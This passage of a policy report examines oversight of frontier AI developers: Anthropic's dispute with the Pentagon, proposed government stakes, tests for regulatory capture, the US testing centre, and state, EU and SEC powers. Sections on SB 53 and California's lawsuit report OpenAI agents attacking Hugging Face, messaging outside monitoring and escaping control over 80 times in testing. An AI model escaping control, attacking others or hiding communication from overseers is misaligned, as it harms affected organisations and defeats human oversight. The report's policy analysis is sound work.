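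On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed similar rulings before. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work, while the California ruling protects Anthropic's business elsewhere in government.

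The government was entitled to choose its own suppliers, as Judge Lin accepted, and one can reasonably argue that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the military uses AI. But if Anthropic had already been in a conservatorship like Fannie Mae's, the conservator could have removed both restrictions with one instruction. Anthropic could not have sued, because the conservator would have controlled the company's lawyers. Its shareholders would also have struggled to sue, since FHFA's statute transfers their rights to the conservator and largely prevents courts from interfering.

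That protection has already affected this dispute. FHFA was among the agencies that stopped using Anthropic's products on Trump's orders, and Judge Lin found that it had acted unlawfully. But the government argued that she could not restrain FHFA as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Anthropic did not reply to the point, so her injunction covers FHFA as an agency but not as conservator. It does not prevent FHFA from making the two mortgage companies drop Anthropic's products.

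Putting an independent agency in charge might not help much. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the SEC, which Congress designed to be somewhat independent of the president, also acted against Claude within days of Trump's post. Legislators who still want an AI conservator should require a judge's approval before or immediately after the appointment, and set an end date that only a court can extend. They should also forbid the conservator from letting the government use a model in ways the company had refused, and allow a body such as the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to sue to enforce these limits.

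### A 5 per cent stake for the government

OpenAI executives suggested a milder form of public ownership, in which the company would give the US government a 5 per cent stake, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026). The stake would have been worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation. Trump said such an arrangement "could be a beautiful thing". In July the talks were still at an early stage, and the plan might need an act of Congress.

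Accounts of the proposal differ. In *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), all leading AI companies would contribute 5 per cent. *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* (Free Press Journal) describes a donation of 1 to 5 per cent to a Public Wealth Fund, which would share the returns from AI with citizens.

The idea has some appeal as a way to share wealth, but it would achieve little as a way to supervise a developer. A 5 per cent shareholder cannot halt a release or name an interim chief executive. The OpenAI Foundation would still appoint OpenAI's directors, and Anthropic's founders and trust would still choose its board.

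The stake would also give the government a reason to avoid strict regulation. If a long safety delay reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government would lose about $4.3 billion on paper. If it held shares in only some developers, it would profit when their competitors performed badly. A fund that could not vote its shares or speak to regulators would reduce the second problem more than the first, because officials would still know that public money was at stake.

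A special share could give the government more control for less money. US Steel gave the government one in 2025 to win approval for its sale to Japan's Nippon Steel, and the government can use it to veto plant closures and some other decisions. A similar share in a frontier developer might carry a veto over the sale or transfer of model weights. The veto would stay in force during a leadership crisis, and no one would have to take over the company. But a government that wanted concessions on surveillance or weapons could withhold its consent to a sale until the developer agreed, so the share's terms should limit the veto to a few listed acts and let the developer challenge its use in court.

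## How to tell whether a regulator has been captured

Before an official bypasses a regulator, or a judge allows it, someone has to show that the regulator is captured and not just weak, unlucky or wrong. Accusations are weak evidence, because people on every side of AI policy make them. In 2025 and 2026, critics of the industry said that developers had persuaded the US government to leave them alone, while a White House adviser said that Anthropic was promoting regulation to hurt its competitors. Both claims can be tested using a method from research on older industries.

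### From Stigler's theory to a stricter test

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He was disputing the view that governments regulate industries mainly to correct market failures. An occupational licence, for example, keeps out people who would compete with existing practitioners. Readers have identified Stigler's article with the idea of "regulatory capture" ever since, although it never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

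Every regulation benefits somebody, so finding out who gained is not enough to establish a regulation's purpose, though Stigler thought it was. A rule can also help both the public and established companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of US drug approval, where the required tests may protect patients, but a large company can afford them far more easily than a small one.

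Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test. Someone who alleges capture must first say what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough for others to prove wrong. They must then show that policy shifted away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Finally, they must show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

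Few accusations of capture pass this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the federal railroad commission. He expected it to become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter, which writers have quoted ever since as proof of capture, shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted. They think the old regulation of US airlines comes closest to passing the test, though even there they find the airlines' part in it hard to prove.

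Much of the argument is over the first step, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one way to define it is by the statutes a legislature has passed. If a statute requires independent safety tests and the agency starts accepting the developer's own tests instead, policy has moved away from the public interest by this definition. Anyone alleging capture would still need evidence that the developer worked to bring about the change.

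Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or the agency replaced. A weakly captured agency needs repair, and an interim authority that displaced it could leave the public with less protection.

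Stigler worried about regulation that keeps competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. Each of the two accusations about AI describes one of these kinds of capture.

### Money, jobs, information and shared outlook

An industry can influence officials with money, through campaign donations and lobbying. It can also threaten them with lawsuits or political trouble, which costs less than donations or lobbying if the threat works. Officials may also go easy on a company they hope to join or used to work for.

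A company can influence a regulator through the information it provides when the regulator cannot check that information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this is especially likely in AI, because policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from the dominant technology companies. A company may also overwhelm a small agency with technical detail.

A shared outlook is the hardest kind of influence to detect. Officials who spend years among an industry's experts, and admire them, may come to think like them without noticing. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss would count it as capture only if companies had deliberately shaped officials' ideas for their own benefit, at the public's expense.

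Whoever diagnoses capture needs to say which kind it is, because different kinds need different remedies. A ban on gifts does not make an agency less dependent on a developer for test results, and hiring more technical staff will not help if they all hope to work for the developer next.

### The same bank, two examiners

The best evidence on how regulators differ in strictness comes from US banking. Since the mid-1990s, a federal agency and a state agency have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Each examination ends in a score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The turns follow a schedule that the bank doesn't choose, so researchers can compare how the two agencies treat the same bank.

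*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared how federal and state examiners rated banks from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners made 62 per cent of all downgrades and 69 per cent of downgrades to a score of 3 or worse. State examiners were more likely to raise a score, which partly undid the federal examiners' work. Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners. States whose examiners were lenient relative to federal ones had more bank failures.

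The reasons for the state examiners' leniency suggest that it was not capture, although it looks like it. Local unemployment explained more of the leniency than any other factor the researchers tested, and shortages of money and skilled staff also mattered. They found no support for corruption, including the hope of a job in banking, as a cause. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a state examiner who spared a bank to protect local jobs would not have been captured, though the decision may have been a costly mistake.

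An AI regulator could adapt this design by giving the same model to two testing teams that cannot see each other's results. There are too few frontier developers for this to provide statistical evidence as strong as fifteen years of bank examinations, but the pattern of results could still be informative. A team that lacks money or skill should miss problems in every developer's models, while a team captured by one developer should be lenient mainly towards that developer. The comparison could not distinguish capture by the whole industry from a lack of skill.

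### Officials who leave for industry

Evidence on the effects of the "revolving door", the movement of staff between government and industry, is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann reported in 2018 that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient towards other likely employers, and the resulting patents were of lower quality, measured by how often later patents cited them.

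Ed deHaan and three co-authors found nearly the opposite in 2015. They studied 336 SEC lawyers in 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally been tougher in enforcing the law, apparently because a strong case showed future employers their skill, though there was some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. Three members of the team that studied bank examiners also traced bank regulators' careers and found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that banks hire regulators to reward leniency.

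Visibility probably explains part of the difference. An SEC lawyer builds a reputation in public, while a patent examiner makes many small decisions that few outsiders notice. Visibility may also matter for people who test AI models. If an agency publishes its evaluations, a tester can impress future employers by finding problems that others missed. If it keeps them secret, the developer is one of the few employers who can see the tester's work, and it may prefer to hire someone who found fewer problems.

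Hiring from frontier developers also has benefits. An agency that refused to do so would exclude many of the people able to check a developer's claims.

### What research on AI policy has found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts said that industry influenced policy by setting the agenda, meaning which problems officials consider. They mentioned direct advocacy in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10 and information management in 9. Most feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, rather than the barriers to competitors that worried Stigler.

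Yet most of the experts interviewed did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. None of them worked for a company developing such models, so loyalty to an employer does not explain their view. The interviews took place before the change of administration in 2025. They recorded opinions about influence and did not measure its effect on any rule.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues are much more alarmed. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* lists 27 ways companies can capture regulation, identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles, and calls the situation an emergency. They acknowledge that the study does not measure how much capture has occurred. The number of instances also depends partly on what journalists choose to report. One of the most common categories was companies breaking or contesting laws on matters such as privacy and copyright, but a company that breaks the law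 may have an honest regulator that hasn't caught it yet.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for information capture in 2,664 public comments sent to US agencies about AI. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should cite the most sources. But in comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. This is good evidence against one form of information capture, but it cannot rule out others, because a company with something important to tell an agency can ask for a private meeting. Trade associations also often speak for the same companies, and they cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses.

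### Signs that can be checked

Each sign below is a reason to look for more evidence. None establishes capture by itself.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would separate the two |
|---|---|---|
| The agency adopts a developer's wording | The developer wrote the best available text | Earlier drafts, the alternatives officials rejected, and whether the change lowered the standard |
| Officials leave for jobs at a developer | Few other employers need their skills | Whether they treated that developer more gently than colleagues did, especially once job talks began |
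| The agency rarely finds fault | The models are safe, or the agency lacks skilled staff | A second team's results on the same models |
| The agency accepts a developer's own tests | Only the developer has the equipment or access | Whether staff repeat a sample of tests, and whose result stands when they differ |
| Lobbying rises sharply | Legislators have proposed more laws | Meeting records, and changes to a rule soon after the meetings |
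| A rule costs small companies more | Safety work has fixed costs | Whether the large companies opposed exemptions for small ones |
| The agency stops publishing results | Secrecy protects the public, or a post is vacant | The order to stop, who asked for it, and what the unpublished reports contain |
| Officials all share the industry's view | The view is correct | Whether they heard dissenting experts and answered them in writing |

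The amount of proof needed should depend on the action it would justify. A legislator can order a second test of a model on suspicion alone, because this does little harm to an honest agency. Taking powers away from the agency should require evidence on all three parts of Carpenter and Moss's test. They admit that their standard will miss some real cases of capture, since companies seldom leave a written record of their intentions. A legislature can make capture easier to detect by requiring officials to log meetings with developers and keep every draft of a rule.

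### The accusation that developers bought light rules

Developers and their allies have spent heavily on lobbying. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying, nearly double its earlier spending, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly triple its earlier spending, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in previous years. By the second quarter, Anthropic was spending more than the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

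Election spending is far larger. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) counts more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors before the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which can spend without limit, and to groups that do not disclose their donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them.

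These sums show that AI companies tried to influence policy, but not that they shared the same goals. Anthropic outspent OpenAI on lobbying in the first half of the year while supporting some safety laws, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards. The timing of the spending also does not establish cause and effect. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links the third-quarter rise to bipartisan criticism and the prospect of more regulation, so the companies may have been responding to a threat.

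The federal government has regulated AI lightly. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, President Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. The US has no general federal statute on frontier AI safety, so Carpenter's method of inferring the public interest from statutes gives little basis for judging this policy. Trump had also campaigned on repealing President Biden's order on AI, and Carpenter and Moss are less inclined to call deregulation capture when voters have had a chance to approve it.

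The government's treatment of Anthropic also fits badly with capture by the industry as a whole. The government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and used export controls to restrict its models, which an administration that simply did what developers wanted probably wouldn't have done. It might have done so if other developers were influencing it. There is strong evidence that the industry tried to influence federal policy, but the evidence that this caused the light rules is circumstantial so far. Messages between companies and the officials who drafted the voluntary pact would be a good place to look for more.

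### The accusation that safety rules shut out rivals

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was largely responsible for a wave of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. He was alleging Stigler's original kind of capture, in which an established company uses safety rules to burden its competitors.

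Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the California law Anthropic had supported exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. That exemption is strong evidence against the charge as Sacks put it, because a rule designed to exclude newcomers would more likely have applied to everyone. The law's heaviest duties fall on Anthropic and on rivals rich enough to meet them.

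A developer can still gain from rules that it sincerely believes in. A company that already runs extensive safety tests would spend less to comply than a large rival that does not, and its reputation for caution may attract customers. To show capture, Sacks would need evidence that Anthropic sought requirements that strengthened its market position but did little for safety. That evidence could come from drafts Anthropic sent to legislators or from its internal estimates of what a bill would cost competitors.

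OpenAI's Sam Altman made the clearest proposal for a barrier to entry in May 2023, when he told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models but exempt smaller companies. Congress did not create the agency, so policy did not shift and no capture occurred, whatever Altman intended.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. This carries some weight because the paper opposes a central AI regulator, and the opposite claim would have strengthened its case. It warns instead that other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, might try to influence such a regulator.

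People who make accusations of capture have interests too. Sacks was a technology investor before joining the White House, and critics of the developers often compete with the developers for influence over policy. Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of some claims of capture for this reason. A self-interested accuser may still be right, so an investigator should check the documents as well as the motive.

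### The US government's testing centre

The federal body closest to a frontier AI regulator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department. In 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Developers share their models with it voluntarily, so a developer that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. This gives the centre a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests.

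ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the US centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, that budget would cover 40 specialists and leave nothing for computing. A centre this small would struggle to check a frontier developer's work even if nobody tried to influence the centre.

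CAISI's leadership has been unstable. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Since then, Arvind Raman, who heads the centre's parent institute, has also been the centre's acting director.

The centre also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had then been asked to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Critics fear the White House will alter or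 suppress findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money.

Outsiders can no longer see the results, a change that plausibly harms the public, but there is no evidence that developers sought it. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Olney would have seen how a company benefits from a respected supervisor that has no power to stop it, but OpenAI may simply want competent testing. The known facts fit political control by the White House at least as well as capture by industry.

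Existing conflict-of-interest law deals mainly with money and jobs. The centre's employees are federal officials, so it is a crime for them to take part in a specific matter that affects their own finances or those of a company with which they are negotiating for a job. Ethics rules generally keep new officials out of matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless the agency authorises them to take part. Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they personally took part while in office.

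But these laws do not generally stop a tester from joining the developer whose model they just evaluated, or from advising it behind the scenes. Paul Christiano has promised to recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI, but in a team of a few dozen, the person who must step aside may be the one who best understands the model.

In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute could state the centre's purpose and require it to publish its findings, which would give courts and Congress a standard for judging its conduct. In the meantime, a congressional committee could ask for the unpublished evaluations, the order that stopped their release, and any messages from developers about them. If the order came from the White House and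 no developer had asked for it, the centre would need protection from political interference, and limits on lobbying would help little.

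## Other public authorities that can act when a regulator does not

When a federal regulator declines to act on a dangerous model, a court will rarely order it to. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that judges should not normally review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. The practical remedy is a second authority with its own power over the developer.

| Authority | What it can demand | What it can stop | What it can fine | How soon |
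|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, under SB 53 | A safety framework, incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Nothing directly | Up to $1 million per violation, through a court | Reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| State attorneys general, under general law | Documents, by subpoena | Unlawful conduct, if a judge agrees | Civil penalties, through a court | Days for an urgent order, months for a full case |
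| New York, under the RAISE Act | A safety framework and incident reports | Nothing directly | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Reports within 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |
| European Commission's AI Office | Documents, and access to a model for testing | A model's sale in the EU | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | Probably weeks or months |
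| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Documents and testimony | Trading in a company's shares, for up to ten business days | Civil penalties | The same day for a trading halt |
| Congressional committees | Documents and testimony | Nothing | Nothing | Days to issue a subpoena, often months to enforce it |

### What California's law leaves out

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. Normally every three months, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

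The duty to report a "critical safety incident" is narrow. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), loss of control over a model or theft of its weights qualifies only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a faction copied a developer's weights during a leadership crisis, the developer would therefore not have to report it unless someone was killed or injured.

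The attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in July 2026 also fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to Politico reporting cited by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. One clause might have applied. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the clause covers agents that merely exchanged messages where nobody was monitoring them.

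OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. The company proposed that developers watch for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not agents that took over only OpenAI's own systems.

Fines are small for companies of this size, and only the attorney general can sue for them (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). Developers also write the frameworks the state judges them by. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the European code of practice. It omits the promise in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger, and it mostly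 covers models released to outsiders. The attorney general could challenge the focus on released models, because SB 53 requires frameworks to address risks from internal use.

Legislators accepted some of these gaps to get the law passed. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they responded to opposition by dropping independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

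### Complaints and lawsuits against OpenAI

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said OpenAI had not applied the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its own framework required at that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but admitted it had no definitive test.

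OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". This helps its defence because SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. But if ambiguity protects a company, it has little reason to write its own rules clearly. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

California's larger case relies on older laws. At the end of September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and other incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, almost four months after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB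 53.

The complaint says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified. The reply is partly fair, because Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts. It doesn't explain the missing documents, although OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Attorney General Bonta's office.

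The suit names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the company. The Foundation's lawyers may now advise its directors to say less at the regular meetings that the 2025 agreement with Bonta requires.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, claiming that they hid ChatGPT's risks from users, according to PBS NewsHour's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). The Florida Department of Legal Affairs also relied on consumer protection and public nuisance law, and asked the court to hold Altman personally liable. California's attorney general is a Democrat and Florida's is a Republican, so a developer that won over one party would still have to deal with the other.

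California is also adding to its powers. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Two new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, create a state-recognised system of AI audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The order and the audit system will not help much in an emergency until agencies write the rules and auditors start work.

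### New York and Brussels

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and legislators amended it in 2026 to make most of its definitions match California's, so it probably shares the gaps in California's law. It creates an AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, but the attorney general would still have to sue for the penalties.

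The European Commission has the strongest powers of any of these authorities. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market. For a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, which is 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation.

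The Commission's main weakness is speed. It can start with a "structured dialogue" before requiring measures, and it must hear the company before fining it. Its power over models never offered in Europe is also doubtful, because the AI Act mainly covers models placed on the EU market. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice, which sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, depending on the harm. Meta refused to sign it. The AI Office could also face political pressure, because it is part of the Commission, which negotiates trade with the United States.

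### Securities regulators and legislatures

Anthropic, SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta have listed shares, and the SEC can punish them for misleading investors. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. OpenAI is still private, but the laws against securities fraud also cover private share sales.

The SEC judges what a company told investors, not whether its model is safe, so a developer that openly disclosed a reckless testing programme might satisfy it. The SEC is useful as a backup mainly because it can question executives under oath and compare their public statements with internal safety reports.

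Congressional committees can question developers about safety directly. However, the majority party usually controls the subpoenas, and a committee cannot enforce them alone. It can ask the Justice Department to prosecute a witness for contempt, but the department answers to the same president as the regulator that failed to act. It can also ask a court to order compliance, but this can take months. A Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a classified advertising website, in October 2015, and a judge did not order the company to comply until the following August. Most companies comply sooner because refusing brings bad publicity.

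### The federal effort to override state law

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws. Supporters of preemption argue that developers should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were trying again to block state enforcement by November.

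President Trump signed an executive order that December directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

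Companies can bring the same kind of challenge. In December 2025 xAI sued Bonta over a different California law, which requires AI companies to disclose their training data. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". That argument is weaker against SB 53 because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets.

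Two proposals in Congress would replace state AI rules with federal ones. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would freeze laws on AI development and require audits of the leading developers every six months, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A Senate draft would go further, imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the government block unsafe models while overriding state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

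Congress had passed no comprehensive AI bill by mid-November, so SB 53 remained in force. The Senate plan would create a power that no state has, but only the federal government would hold it. If federal officials then declined to block a dangerous model, a state might have no AI law left to respond with.

A preemption law like the House draft would probably suspend most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. General laws on fraud, unfair business practices and public nuisance would be more likely to survive, depending on the wording. California's case against OpenAI is therefore safer than one based on SB 53, although OpenAI could argue that a nuisance claim about AI testing amounts to state regulation of AI development.

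Bonta's 2025 agreement with the OpenAI Foundation might also remain enforceable if Congress preempted state regulation of AI. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Supreme Court let passengers enforce an airline's own promises even though Congress had preempted state regulation of air fares. A judge might apply the same reasoning to promises OpenAI made in a contract.

Preemption would not affect European law, SEC powers or congressional subpoenas, unless Congress deliberately changed the two federal powers. A legislator who supports preemption but wants a backup could add a sentence to the bill that preserves general state law and lets state attorneys general enforce the new federal standard.

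### What makes a backup independent

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that overlapping agencies can make a government more reliable, much as spare systems do in an aircraft. Suppose three authorities each have a 30 per cent chance of overlooking a serious incident. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three overlook it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent.

If all three agencies depend on the developer to report incidents, and the developer misses one in five, the chance that nobody acts rises to about 22 per cent. A fourth agency reading the same reports would lower it only to about 21 per cent. Another source of information, such as reports from victims like Hugging Face, would help more.

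Authorities also need independence from politicians. Congress has traditionally given the heads of some agencies fixed terms and let the president dismiss them only for a reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1935. In 2020 it struck down similar protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and it later did the same for the single director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency.

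The court then turned to agencies run by several members. In May 2025 it let Trump keep members of two employment boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals. That September it let him do the same to an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, and agreed to reconsider the 1935 decision. It heard arguments in December.

A legislator designing a federal AI agency should therefore plan for a president who can dismiss its leaders. A fixed term has a drawback anyway, because it also keeps a captured official in place. Congress could instead require the agency to open an inquiry within, say, ten days of a serious incident and publish the result. Judges who will not review an agency's decision not to act can still order it to take a specific step that a statute requires. States can still protect their own officials from dismissal, because the federal rulings do not limit those protections.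 California's governor, for example, cannot dismiss the state's elected attorney general.

### Inspectors general

An inspector general investigates a federal agency from within and reports to both its head and Congress. Inspectors general can read their agency's records and subpoena documents from companies. When an inspector general reports a particularly serious problem, the agency's head must send the report to Congress within seven days. The Commerce Department's inspector general could investigate why the federal AI testing centre stopped publishing its evaluations, and whether a developer had asked it to stop.

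An inspector general cannot stop a release or overrule the agency. The job has also become less secure. Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful that September but did not reinstate anyone.

The White House has no inspector general. If the testing centre's senior officials move there as reported, some of their work may fall outside the Commerce inspector general's jurisdiction. Congress could prevent this by stating in the centre's founding law that the Commerce inspector general covers its work wherever its staff are based.

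### Letting public-interest groups enforce the law

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite observed that a regulator can become lenient toward a company after years of dealing with it. They proposed a different safeguard, which was to give a public-interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat at negotiations, and the same right to sue. A regulator that ignored a violation would then risk being exposed by a group that had seen the same evidence.

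The company might also try to win over the group. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting other groups compete for the role, so that a group that became too friendly with the company could lose it.

Current AI law gives outside groups much less power than US environmental law does. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of violating SB 53, but it could not sue and could see only what OpenAI had published. Under the Clean Water Act, people harmed by pollution can sue the polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case.

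Such rights can be abused. Almost anyone could sue under California's unfair competition law until 2004, when voters limited private suits to people who had lost money or property. Supporters of the change said lawyers were threatening small businesses over trivial violations. Access to information is also riskier in AI than in water pollution, because criminals could learn from a leaked safety test how to misuse a model.

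A narrower right would avoid most of this. A legislature could license two or three groups with security-cleared staff and let them read incident reports. These groups could ask a judge to enforce reporting and publication duties, but could not seek damages. Sixty days' notice would be far too long for a model due out next week, so the judge should be able to shorten the notice period.

### Duplication, conflicting orders and the mildest regulator

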